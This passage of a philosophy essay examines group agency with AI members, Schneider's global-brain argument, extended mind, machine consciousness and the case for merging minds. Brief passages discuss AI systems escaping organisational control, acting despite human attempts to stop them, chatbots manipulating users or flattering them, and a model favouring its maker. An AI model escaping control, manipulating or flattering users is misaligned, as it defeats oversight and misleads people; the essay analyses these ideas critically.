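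The discursive dilemma can also arise in a group with AI members. If an AI system replaces judge C and gives the same answers, the table of votes doesn't change and the court faces the same choice. The puzzle requires only that each member give consistent answers, whether or not any member understands the law or feels sorry for the victim.

Suppose judges A and B are two copies of one language model and always agree. They win every vote, so the majority's answers are the model's answers. Those answers are always consistent, and the dilemma never arises. Judge C can still speak and vote but can never affect the result. An observer who saw only the verdicts might think the court was unusually harmonious. So a mixed group can score high on rational unity because some of its members no longer influence its decisions.

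AI members would also weaken the connection between a group's views and those of the people in it. List notes that people make up group agents, whereas they usually only cause AI systems to exist. An engineer may train a model, but its judgments aren't made up of hers the way a court's verdict is made up of its judges' opinions. When an all-human court votes on the premises, the judges' opinions and the rule settle the verdict, but the human judges' opinions may not be enough if the third judge is an AI system. If the two people split on the duty of care, the AI system decides that premise, and perhaps the case. A board with enough AI members could follow policies that nobody could predict from its human members' opinions on any subject.

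Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks the law could have filled this one by holding the company itself responsible. He says an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. A company can meet the first condition with the help of, say, an ethics committee.

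On List's account, individuals share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. If an AI system carried out decisions instead, fewer people would share responsibility. If it also replaced the ethics committee, it would have to be able to respond to moral reasons for the company to be fit to bear responsibility. List thinks an AI system could do so in principle, but he did not claim in 2021 that any existing one did. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that agreements to transfer liability can fill the gap in responsibility only if holding the group responsible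 is separately justified. The point about transfers seems right, since an agreement can settle who pays without showing that anyone deserves the blame.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

List and Pettit's groups have members and some procedure for making decisions. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, is interested in a much looser and larger kind of collective, which people might join without anyone asking them. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

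1. AI gets smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. One or more of these systems is a global brain. It is spread across the internet, well integrated and adaptive, and it includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become two-way nodes in a global brain by "wiring in" to it.
4. If all of this happens, the wired-in people become part of a global brain.
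5. So wired-in people become part of a global brain.

Hyperintelligence includes superintelligence, which would outdo people at everything, but also what Schneider calls savant systems, which far outdo people at some things and are strikingly bad at others. She thinks today's language models are savant systems because they can draw on much of the internet to write ten pages in seconds, yet they also invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. So she takes the premise to be true already. She defines hyperintelligence this broadly partly because she thinks that people who wait for a machine with exactly human abilities may overlook the hyperintelligent systems that already exist.

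For the global brain premise, Schneider points to companies like Alphabet, whose email, maps, search and documents share data and increasingly work as one system. Companies have commercial reasons to integrate their services further, and governments have reasons of surveillance and security. She offers a working definition of where this could lead. A global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that

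1. is a complex adaptive system, meaning that, like an economy, it has many parts that learn from one another and is partly decentralised;
2. draws on a significant amount of what is on the internet;
3. has many of the human brain's cognitive and perceptual capacities, such as attention, memory and face recognition;
4. includes nodes, such as data centres, cameras and human users;
5. either makes decisions and pursues goals autonomously or is under an organisation's control.

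Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if it is only under an organisation's control, and autonomous if it pursues goals of its own. A leashed-in brain might escape that control. Unlike earlier writers who expected the internet to become conscious, she doesn't claim that either kind would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness.

Her autonomous kind of global brain needn't have beliefs or desires either. She borrows her sense of "agential" from AI safety and cybersecurity, where it means being able to act independently, perhaps despite human attempts to stop it. This is a weaker requirement than List's. By his standard, a leashed-in global brain might not be an agent at all. If Alphabet controlled one completely, Alphabet would be the agent and the global brain would be its equipment.

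A node is anything that supplies sensory information or computes a function for the system. A camera on a beach that only sends pictures is a "U-node", while a "d-node" also receives feedback. Brain implants might one day make people d-nodes, but Schneider thinks a phone is enough. For example, a video app uses what you watch to choose what to show you, which affects what you watch next.

Schneider believes the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes, but she leaves the global brain premise unsettled. Governments may be running "shadow megasystems" that combine public services with secret data, and outsiders can't tell how capable or integrated these are. If the premise isn't true yet, she expects it to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances. Read strictly, though, the nodes premise can't be true until there is a global brain for people to be nodes in. Schneider's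 evidence supports the narrower claim that many people are already in feedback loops with today's services.

### Loss of control and loss of freedom

A megasystem is a network of connected AI services, which may belong to one company or to several that compete. Schneider and Kyle Kilian describe a "megasystem control problem", in which each company might manage its own product well and still have no control over what emerges when the products interact. This differs from the familiar worry about controlling a single system that is more intelligent than we are. Schneider compares the usual focus on single systems to studying one bird in order to explain a flock. No company or government has authority over the whole network.

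Her evidence that such systems might organise themselves is suggestive at best. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over their opponents. This shows that competition can produce tactics nobody planned. But the players were in one small world with one set of rules, so the result doesn't show that rival companies' services would join into a single system.

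She adds that we may not be able to tell where a megasystem begins and ends. A single app can belong to several networks, some of them secret, so even a specialist may not know which networks a user belongs to. That is a good reason for concern, but it also makes her conclusion hard to check, because it is difficult to show that a particular person is part of a global brain if nobody can tell where it ends.

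The parts of a system can lose freedom as the whole forms. Schneider, following Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier, calls this "dissolvence". Cells in an animal can't do everything they could do as separate organisms, but the animal processes information better than they could. People who form a society give up some of the freedom they would have under anarchy. The three-judge court is another example, because the judges' votes on liability no longer count once the court decides to vote on the premises.

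Users of AI services lose some freedom too. If your office edits everything in Google Docs, you can't really opt out and still do your job. Schneider also fears that people will gradually lose agency as chatbots learn to manipulate them. But lost freedom is a poor sign that a new mind has formed. A junction with traffic lights doesn't think, even though drivers lose the freedom to cross whenever they like and the traffic flows better.

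### Does being a node make someone part of a mind?

Schneider offers almost no separate defence of her fourth premise, which moves from nodes to parts. It hardly needs one, because her definition of a global brain already includes human users. But the definition also includes cameras and data centres. A person could therefore be part of a global brain in just the way that a camera is, so we can't infer much about shared minds from that.

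Being a d-node is a form of coupling that falls well short of membership in a group agent. A supermarket with a loyalty card, for example, records what you buy and sends you vouchers, the vouchers change what you buy, and the shop changes what it stocks. You are in a two-way loop with a large adaptive organisation, but you are still a customer and not part of the shop. A board member's opinion about prices, by contrast, enters the company's deliberations as an opinion, and the company's view depends partly on it, as a court's view depends on its judges' views. When you linger on a video, the app gets information from you, but you haven't given an opinion.

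Schneider might reply that neurons are parts of a mind even though they don't have opinions. That's true, so a part of a mind doesn't need to have opinions. But we count neurons as parts of a mind because we already know that the person whose brain they are in has one. To say the same of d-nodes, we would first need to know that the global brain has a mind, by List's functional standard or some other. Schneider doesn't try to establish this, so the argument can show at most that people are parts of a very large system that processes information.

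Schneider also asks whether a d-node's own thinking extends into the network. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to most claims of this kind. They argue that information from a laptop or notebook reaches the brain through the senses and isn't integrated with the brain's processing as the brain's own parts are. Schneider doesn't try to settle the dispute, but she doubts that using a laptop is enough. Implants are a stronger case. She borrows an example from Andy Clark, in which a woman called Diva loses the ability to divide numbers after brain damage and a silicon chip restores it. The chip does what the damaged tissue used to do, so it seems fair to call it part of Diva's thinking. Schneider and Joseph Corabi argue that a device outside the body could play the same role if its wireless connection to the brain were rich enough.

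But as with the engineer and her assistant, a device that enlarges one person's mind doesn't join it to another. Diva could rely on her chip for every division she does without being part of any mind but her own, and a user with no implant could be part of a network that influences her every day.

### How well mixed groups think

We can study how well a network solves problems without deciding whether it has a mind. Hemmatian and colleagues divide what groups do into five kinds of task: competing, coordinating, cooperating, spreading information or behaviour, and making collective decisions. These tasks have different standards of success, none of which involves conscious experience, and a network that is good at one task may be bad at another.

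They also distinguish collective cognition from hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines together do better than either could alone and keep learning from each other. A mixed team might pursue its goal as a unit and still do worse than its best member, so showing that people and AI systems think together doesn't show that they should.

In experiments with human groups, densely connected groups do best on easy problems, because a good answer quickly reaches everyone. On hard problems with many tempting but mediocre answers, groups with fewer connections tend to do better, because their members pursue different ideas for longer. Hemmatian and colleagues report a similar pattern in groups made entirely of language models, where moderately sparse networks worked best. Combining people's independent judgments improves accuracy, but once people see each other's answers, their opinions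 converge and the group can become less accurate and more confident. In models of connected groups, the members reliably reach a consensus, but it is accurate only if influence is widely spread.

This casts doubt on Schneider's suggestion that repeated rounds of emergence and dissolvence could make a global brain process information more and more efficiently. A network is efficient when information travels through it in few steps, and on hard problems such a network may settle too early on a bad answer. If most people also got most of what they read through a few companies' models, influence would be concentrated. A global brain might then become less intelligent as it became more unified. However, this extrapolates from small groups to a planet. Hemmatian and colleagues say that our understanding of mixed groups is "in its infancy", and they warn that a result for one kind of task may not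 hold for another.

Two experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues cite give some direct evidence about mixed groups. In one, bots placed among human players helped them to coordinate. In the other, an AI "social planner" increased cooperation by changing who was connected to whom, without needing to offer the players an opinion. So an AI system can shape how a group thinks even if it never votes, much as a chair does by choosing whether the judges vote on the premises or on liability.

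Mixed groups can also fail in ways that their members find hard to notice. Trading algorithms that react alike can make markets volatile, and a clinical team can miss a diagnosis because its members are wrong about which person or machine is responsible for which judgment. Hemmatian and colleagues expect human gatekeepers, who stand between a network of AI agents and the rest of a team, to become especially important. A gatekeeper can stop an error from reaching her colleagues, but she can also keep out the one dissenting answer that would have corrected one of their own mistakes.

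## The view that human and machine minds cannot merge

People and AI systems can solve problems together while each person's mind stays separate. Some philosophers think human and machine minds cannot go beyond this and merge, or that merging would be a disaster. They have at least four independent reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Otto's notebook and Diva's chip

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for extended cognition in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their best-known example, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) retells, a man called Otto has a poor memory and always carries a notebook. When he needs a fact, he regularly and almost automatically looks it up there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that his remembering is spread across his brain and the notebook.

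They make this claim about only some of the things a person uses. Under Clark's rough test, the resource must be reliably available and regularly used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically.

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with the person. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

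Adams and Aizawa judge whether something thinks by the kind of process that goes on inside it. They hold that thinking has to involve "nonderived content", meaning states that represent something without relying on social convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it would, but your memory of your kitchen represents the kitchen without any such agreement. Otto's notebook holds only written words, which get their meaning from convention, as the flag does. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information on different principles from tools, and that tools are too varied for one science to cover both.

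In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that it would be just as silly to ask why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought it saw a spiral, since a neuron can be part of something that thinks without thinking itself. He also imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of text they have seen, to read later. We would count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words in them are as conventional as the words in Otto's notebook.

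That removes one reason for excluding the notebook, but we still need a reason to include it. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they also require the system to do something meaningful that it takes responsibility for as a whole. A person with a chatbot would struggle to meet this condition. If the chatbot invents a reference, the person can apologise for using it and the chatbot can produce an apology too, but it is hard to see what would count as the pair taking responsibility.

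Clark's Diva, whose chip restores her ability to divide, is a stronger case than Otto. In *Where is my mind?*, a 2009 letter to the London Review of Books, Clark starts with a real experiment in which researchers damaged one of a lobster's neurons and put in a silicon circuit that took over its job of controlling chewing. Once we accept Diva's circuit as part of her thinking, he asks us to imagine it in a portable device that connects to her brain wirelessly, and then through her eyes or ears. He thinks none of these changes matters. The wireless version isn't very fanciful. Schneider describes a project to build an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, and as far as she knew its processor was outside the body.

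The difference between a circuit in the brain and a device used through eyes and ears matters more than Clark allows. With the circuit, Diva finds that she knows the answer, but when she reads a number off a calculator she can wonder whether she pressed the wrong key. Clark answers that people also consult things inside their own heads, as when they picture a long division on paper and read off the result. He also mentions trials of glasses that improved recall by flashing reminders too briefly for the wearer to notice. The glasses are more like the circuit than a calculator is, but only because the wearer gets no chance to doubt the reminder.

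This is a problem for people who want to treat AI as part of the self. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI now shapes what people notice and how they reason, so safety research should study the person and the AI system as one unit. They warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgment without reflection, and they want AI systems to show their sources and uncertainty so that users keep checking. But Clark's test requires automatic acceptance, which he contrasts with the way we scrutinise other people's opinions. A user who checks what her assistant tells her is treating it like a colleague, so by Clark's test it is not part of her mind. It comes closer to meeting the test as she hands over more of her judgment.

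Gutoreva and colleagues' evidence is mostly about influence. They note that people accept Spotify's yearly summary of their listening as knowledge about themselves, but people accept horoscopes the same way. They suggest measuring coupling by the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI system's, which is roughly how well one predicts the other. By this measure, two strangers who read the same weather forecast would be strongly coupled in their decisions about whether to take an umbrella. Gutoreva and colleagues defend their view only at the level of function, and they say nobody has directly validated it.

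The idea that minds can extend beyond the body also gives little reason to hope for shared experiences. Schneider notes that many of its defenders don't claim that consciousness extends beyond the body.

### A hundred feelings and one more

William James gave the classic argument against combining experiences in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain the same feeling it was before, with no awareness of the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The others might have caused it, but it wouldn't be made of them. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is aware of the whole sentence.

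James argues against the kind of hivemind that interests Danaher and Petersen, one made up of its members' mental lives. His argument doesn't apply to Schwitzgebel's conscious United States, which would have its own experience in addition to its citizens'. James came to dislike his conclusion, and by *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909) he believed that smaller consciousnesses could be parts of larger ones, though he thought he had to give up ordinary logic to say so.

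In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs tries to reach a similar view without giving up the logic, mainly by denying that an experience can have only one subject. When your fingertip touches a table, you touch the table too, but there is only one contact. If experiences work this way, a whole can have its parts' experiences, and James's extra, hundred-and-first feeling is unnecessary.

James could answer that a whole that has twelve experiences of single words still has no experience of a sentence. Roelofs accepts that the parts' experiences must also be unified, and looks for that unity in how the parts are connected. The twelve men in James's example have no such connection, since each is left alone with his own word. Even if they told each other their words, each would be aware of the sentence separately, without a single awareness that they all shared. So Roelofs needs a closer connection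 than talking, and it is an open question whether any link between a person and a machine could supply it.

The philosopher Sam Coleman raises a different difficulty. Suppose one subject sees only red and another sees only blue. A combined mind that saw both colors would have neither subject's point of view, because seeing red and nothing else isn't like seeing red next to blue. A defender of Roelofs can reply that the first subject doesn't experience her lack of blue, so the combined mind could have her experience of red while also seeing blue.

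That works fairly well for colours, but thoughts about oneself are harder. Suppose a member in Leeds thinks "I'm in Leeds" and a member in Turin thinks "I'm in Turin". If the whole has both thoughts, it seems to think it is in two places. Perhaps it is, since it has parts in both. But if the member in Leeds thinks "I'm alone", that may be true of her and false of the whole. If the whole thinks it too, either "I" in its thought doesn't refer to the whole, or the whole is mistaken.

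Roelofs gives good reason to doubt that sharing an experience is contradictory, but that doesn't show that it ever happens. James's argument also doesn't rule out a wholly new experience. He allowed that some curious law of nature might produce one whenever the right existing feelings came together.

### Whether the machine would feel anything

A person can't share experiences with an AI system that has none. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, although he didn't understand a word. Searle thought that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet. In his view, a machine without neurons could think if it had the same causal powers as a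 brain, but it wouldn't get them just by running the right software.

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth ties experience to being alive, a property that software might lack. A brain has to keep its body within the narrow limits the body can survive, and Seth thinks that emotions and moods are fundamentally perceptions of how well it is doing this. He also doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way we can separate a program from the computer that runs it.

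Ned Block, who used the example of a billion people with radios to challenge functionalism, gives a more cautious version in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He distinguishes the computations that go on in a brain from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Advanced AI systems are better candidates for consciousness than very simple animals if consciousness depends on the computations, but worse candidates if it depends on the mechanisms. Block doesn't claim to know which it depends on, but he thinks most current theories ignore the second possibility.

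Functionalists often reply with Chalmers's 1995 argument. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly what the neurons did. You go on saying that the coffee smells wonderful. If your experience were fading, you would become more and more wrong about it even though your reasoning still worked. Chalmers finds that hard to believe and concludes that your experience would probably stay the same. Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does, since a neuron's signals are closely connected to its chemistry and its need for energy. He may be right, but he has to show that the chemistry matters to experience and not just to keeping the cell alive.

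### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported something in a language model that resembles a global workspace, a structure many scientists associate with consciousness. According to global workspace theory, most of what a brain does is automatic and inaccessible. The paper gives the example of the circuits that adjust your posture while you read. The theory holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the brain's other systems can read.

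Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace mainly in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to those numbers would affect what the model was ready to say, then or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

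$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Applying $J_\ell$ to the numbers at any point ranks the words the model is disposed to say. The averaging picks out words the model could say if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to say them.

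The words were often steps in the model's reasoning. When the model had to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence, 9 appeared in the ranking and then 7. Changing the words also changed the reasoning. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider", the model answered that the animal had eight legs instead of six. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French but could still continue it in Spanish. Suppressing the whole workspace left the model fluent but much worse at reasoning in several steps.

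All of this concerns access, meaning whether information is available for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. One of their results shows why access and experience are easy to confuse. They told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, but the bridge appeared in the workspace anyway, along with the word "damn". Across 40 such tests, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials. This doesn't establish that the model was annoyed with itself, as the word might suggest. The researchers haven't shown that the failure caused the word to appear, and a word can affect a system's processing without anyone feeling annoyed.

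Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, hold in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They think this leaves no further question about experience to answer. Even so, they list important differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body or lasting memory of a conversation, and within each pass information only moves forward through the layers, whereas a brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back. Evidence that ideas enter the model's workspace all at once or not at all, as they do in people, is still incomplete.

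In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness found so far by examining the inside of a language model. They remain very uncertain whether the model feels anything, and they aren't sure that the accessible information forms a unified stream. It might be a collection of items that become available by separate routes. If so, the model may not yet have a single point of view for a person to merge with.

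The study gives Searle, Seth and Block no strong reason to change their minds. It shows that part of a language model plays a role like that of a workspace in the brain, and they doubt that playing this role is enough for experience. The finding should make functionalists take machine experience more seriously, but it can't show that functionalism is true.

It may do more to weaken Adams and Aizawa's case. They argue that brain states don't get their meaning by convention, partly because nobody can get at a particular brain state to assign it a meaning. Much the same is true of the numbers inside a language model. Training produced them, and researchers needed a new technique to read them. An AI system is therefore more plausibly doing some thinking of its own than a notebook is. But if it does its own thinking, it looks more like a second mind than an extension of the user's.

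### Who would be left afterwards

Even if the merger works and somebody has the resulting experiences, that person might not be you. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design that sells, among other things, a "Hive Mind" chip that lets you experience your loved ones' innermost thoughts. She thinks a customer should first ask whether they would still be the same person afterward.

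Many enthusiasts assume that they would survive merging with AI, because they think a person is a pattern of information processing and survives as long as the pattern does. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a machine scans your brain and builds an android with the same pattern while you are still alive, the android isn't you. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to be the same person, and she suggests that a person also has to follow a continuous path through space and time.

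Gradual enhancement avoids the copying problem but still changes the pattern. A person survives learning to drive but might not survive the replacement of most of her memories and habits. Schneider thinks that people who identify themselves with a pattern have no good way to say where the limit is. A customer who bought one chip a month could pass it without noticing. If chips can't support experience, she could also lose some of her capacity to feel with each part of the brain she replaced. Schneider thinks we know too little about what a person is to take the risk lightly, though she doesn't claim to know that merging would kill anyone.

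Derek Parfit would reply, as he argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that survival in the strict sense isn't what we should care about. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, you would have counted that as surviving, so it would be odd to call it death when both halves survive. Yet you can't be both of the people who wake up, since they are two different people. Parfit concludes that what matters is the psychological connection between you and a future person, and that you can have this connection without being that person.

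In an earlier paper, *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit applied the same idea to two people who become one. The new person would keep the traits they shared, and some of their conflicting desires would cancel out or become more moderate. He thought only very self-satisfied people would call such changes death, since many people would welcome them.

This is a good reply to Schneider's point about copies, because Parfit can agree that the android isn't you but deny that this makes it a bad outcome. The reply is less reassuring about joining a very large system. Parfit's connections come in degrees, and they include carrying out your earlier intentions as well as remembering your past. Suppose the engineer from the footbridge joins a system that also contains ten million other people. The system keeps all her memories and her intention to ring her sister on Sunday, but it also has ten million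 other people's plans for Sunday, and it never makes the call. By Parfit's own standard, a good deal of what mattered has been lost. Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that a person is unified mainly by having to act as one, would presumably say that even more has been lost.

A merger between two similar people might preserve nearly everything that Parfit cares about, while very little of it might survive a merger with a planet-wide network. He gives us a reason not to fear every merger, but we would still have to assess the particular merger being proposed.

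### Contradiction, obstacle or loss

Only James's argument would show that a merger is contradictory, and it assumes that each experience must belong to a single subject. Even if that premise is true, the argument would rule out only mergers in which people's experiences remain their own while also belonging to a larger mind. A group could still act as one, and a new subject could still replace the old ones. Roelofs gives a coherent way to deny the premise, so nobody has yet shown a contradiction.

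As Clark points out, Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend beyond the brain and deny only that human minds do so at present. They don't claim to have found a reason why human and machine minds can never merge. Their objection leaves a technical obstacle that closer links between people and machines might remove, but engineers can't remove it until philosophers agree on what makes something part of a mind.

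The biological objection also describes an obstacle, perhaps a permanent one for ordinary computers. If Seth is right, better software won't remove it, but a machine built from living tissue might. Even if the objection holds, a person could still have machine parts that feel nothing. Diva's chip presumably has no experiences, and she does division perfectly well with it, though she couldn't share an experience with it.

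Schneider's worry about loss arises only if some kind of merger, or at least a serious attempt at one, is possible. Someone certain that minds can't merge has no reason to fear a successful merger, though they might still fear the surgery involved in an attempt. People also sometimes accept large losses to get something they want more, so we would need to know what they would gain before deciding whether to merge.

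## The case for merging

People who favour merging give two different reasons. Some think it would be a good way to live, with closer relationships and greater achievements than separate people can manage. Others think it would protect us from AI systems that might otherwise leave us behind. Merging could be worthwhile for the first reason even if AI were harmless, and for the second even if merging were unpleasant. Enthusiasts often switch between the two reasons, which makes the weak points of each easy to miss.

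### An invitation to join

Danaher and Petersen argue that merging could be a good way to live. They imagine a collective like the Borg from *Star Trek* arriving tomorrow, except that joining is voluntary. They focus on the narrow hivemind, in which individuals dissolve into the whole, because they expect technology to make it possible eventually.

Their opening argument is meant only to win the idea a hearing:

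1. Moral norms have changed dramatically over time and differ between cultures.
2. If so, we should accept that our present norms may be wrong, and be willing to experiment with others.
3. The Western belief that individuals matter most is one of our present norms.
4. So we should be open to alternatives to it, including the hivemind.

A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and thought that women should have fewer legal rights than men. Few people openly defend either view now. Danaher and Petersen add that individualism is fairly recent and local. Early Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists reject the Western individualist idea of the self. They accept that openness has limits, since we couldn't judge the alternatives without any standards. They therefore propose to judge the hivemind by goods that people already value.

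History supports advocates of merging less than it seems to. Ending slavery and giving women legal rights both meant taking more individuals seriously as individuals, so someone who learned from those changes might expect the next one to do the same. Experiments are also most useful when you can stop them. A person who tries living in a commune can leave and tell her friends what it was like, but a person who joins a narrow hivemind can't leave to describe it.

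Danaher and Petersen also think we could reach a narrow hivemind by small steps, each of which our current values might justify. A button on your skull might let you silently tell your husband that you want to leave a party. A better device might let a grandmother watch through a parent's eyes as the baby takes its first steps. People would probably buy both. But the grandmother enjoys the view because she is still the baby's grandmother. The final step would take that away, so the value of the earlier steps doesn't show that the final one is good.

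### Four goods

Danaher and Petersen argue that a hivemind would serve four goods well enough to be worth wanting, even if merging meant giving up other things. Every way of life involves such losses. Devoted parents, for example, may give up some success at work.

The first is intimacy. Friends and lovers try to get past each other's exteriors and never wholly succeed, because their minds remain separate. Sharing experience would remove that barrier. Danaher and Petersen answer the objection that intimacy needs two people by saying that members of a broad hivemind would still be distinct. They add that nothing in the logic of intimacy rules out a complete merger. This is doubtful, because someone who longs to be understood usually wants another person to understand them, and after a complete merger there is no other person. Intimacy therefore gives us a reason to want more shared experience,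 but not so much that we become a narrow hivemind.

Solving problems and achieving goals also make life better, and people do both mostly in groups. Danaher and Petersen say that an untrained chimpanzee in the wild would outlive an untrained human every time, because people depend on tools and techniques that they inherit from others. Scientists now work in large teams, and sometimes no single author understands a whole paper. Danaher and Petersen conclude that further progress will require more rational unity, perhaps enough to be called a "hivemind". They answer the objection that individuals should do the achieving by saying that curing cancer matters much more than who cures it. That seems right about cancer, but greater unity doesn't always make a group better at solving problems. In the experiments on human networks that Hemmatian and colleagues review, groups with fewer connections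 tended to do better on hard problems.

Danaher and Petersen's argument from impartiality draws on Parfit, who thought people would care less about whose good was at stake if they stopped believing in a deep, separate self. Some Buddhist writers likewise blame attachment to the self for greed and jealousy. Danaher and Petersen think a hivemind would perfect altruism because the distinctions between people would disappear. They concede that individualism also supports virtues, such as courage and charity.

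If everyone in one valley merged, they would stop quarrelling over water, but the new mind might be as grasping towards people in the next valley as they were. The Borg are highly unified, and they treat outsiders appallingly. A hivemind that included everyone would have no outsiders to mistreat or be generous to.

The last good is a meaningful life. On most secular theories, meaning comes from feeling fulfilled, doing something valuable, or both. Danaher and Petersen follow the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan in arguing that neither requires a single, separate self, and they think a collective could have both. They also borrow Robert Nozick's idea that people find meaning by joining something larger than themselves. A collective might outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders, so a person who joined one might share in a very long or even endless life.

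This shows that the collective could have a meaningful life, but a prospective member would want to know more than that. A founder gets nothing from her company's success a century after her death. She may be glad to think of that success while she is alive, but it doesn't make her life any longer.

### Whether history counts against it

One objection to merging is that communist and nationalist governments put the group above the individual, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen reply that those regimes weren't trying to build a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and bring about equality and freedom, and nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. Both sacrificed people partly because they believed a utopia would justify it, whereas a hivemind can be one good option among many. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that earlier attempts may have failed because people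 couldn't stop being individuals, an obstacle technology might remove.

They are right about the regimes' aims, but the objection is about how leaders, whatever their aims, treat people once they think that only the group matters. The historical warning applies to a stage that a society would pass through on its way to becoming a hivemind, when its members could still suffer separately but the collective already counted for more than they did.

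The point about technology may even make the warning more serious. People under those regimes could still think for themselves, and some hid, fled or resisted. A device that joined their minds would have made all three harder.

### Consent and euthanasia

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should be forced to join a hivemind. A critic might object that consent matters only to individualists, so people who embrace the hivemind have no reason to require it. Danaher and Petersen reply that many of us still live in an individualist world and should follow its rules when leaving it. Consent might still matter in partly merged societies, even if only for "legacy reasons".

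One could also object that joining a hivemind is like agreeing to become a slave, which consent can't make legitimate. Danaher and Petersen point out that slavery is so terrible partly because slaves lose their freedom while keeping their sense of being individuals. People in a broad hivemind could keep both, and should be free to leave. They compare joining a narrow hivemind, which ends the self, to consensual euthanasia or suicide. If you think people can rationally consent to die for something of much greater value, such as an end to suffering, you should think they can consent to joining. In a footnote, they add that parts of the person, including some of her capacity for experience, would survive inside the hivemind, which might make joining easier to justify than dying. They still advise people to try milder forms first.

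The comparison with euthanasia is a good answer to the claim that consent is impossible, but it makes merging harder to recommend. People who accept euthanasia usually have in mind someone whose life has become unbearable, and most people invited to join a hivemind would have no such reason. To justify merging, the four goods would have to matter as much as ending terrible suffering.

The footnote also raises a difficulty about informed consent. A patient who chooses euthanasia at least knows that her suffering will stop. If a person joined a hivemind and some of her capacity for experience carried on inside it, there might be suffering and nobody left who could withdraw her consent. Trying a milder form of merging first wouldn't tell her much about that risk.

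### From other people to AI systems

All of this concerns merging with other humans. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020), Danaher's announcement of the paper on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes it as a case for merging with "the minds of other people". Extending the case to AI systems requires further premises, which differ from one good to another.

To help with problem-solving, an AI system only has to be good at solving problems, whether or not it feels anything. Intimacy requires a system with experiences to share, and nobody has shown that any existing system has them. Impartiality depends on what the system aims at. Merging with a person adds her interests to those the collective cares about, but a system with no interests adds none, and one trained to favour its maker might make the collective less impartial. An AI system could help a collective do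 valuable things, but if meaning also requires fulfilment, someone has to feel fulfilled.

The case for merging with AI is strongest for problem-solving, but that is also where people need merging least. The trio at the footbridge, for example, solved their problem without it.

### Merging as a defence

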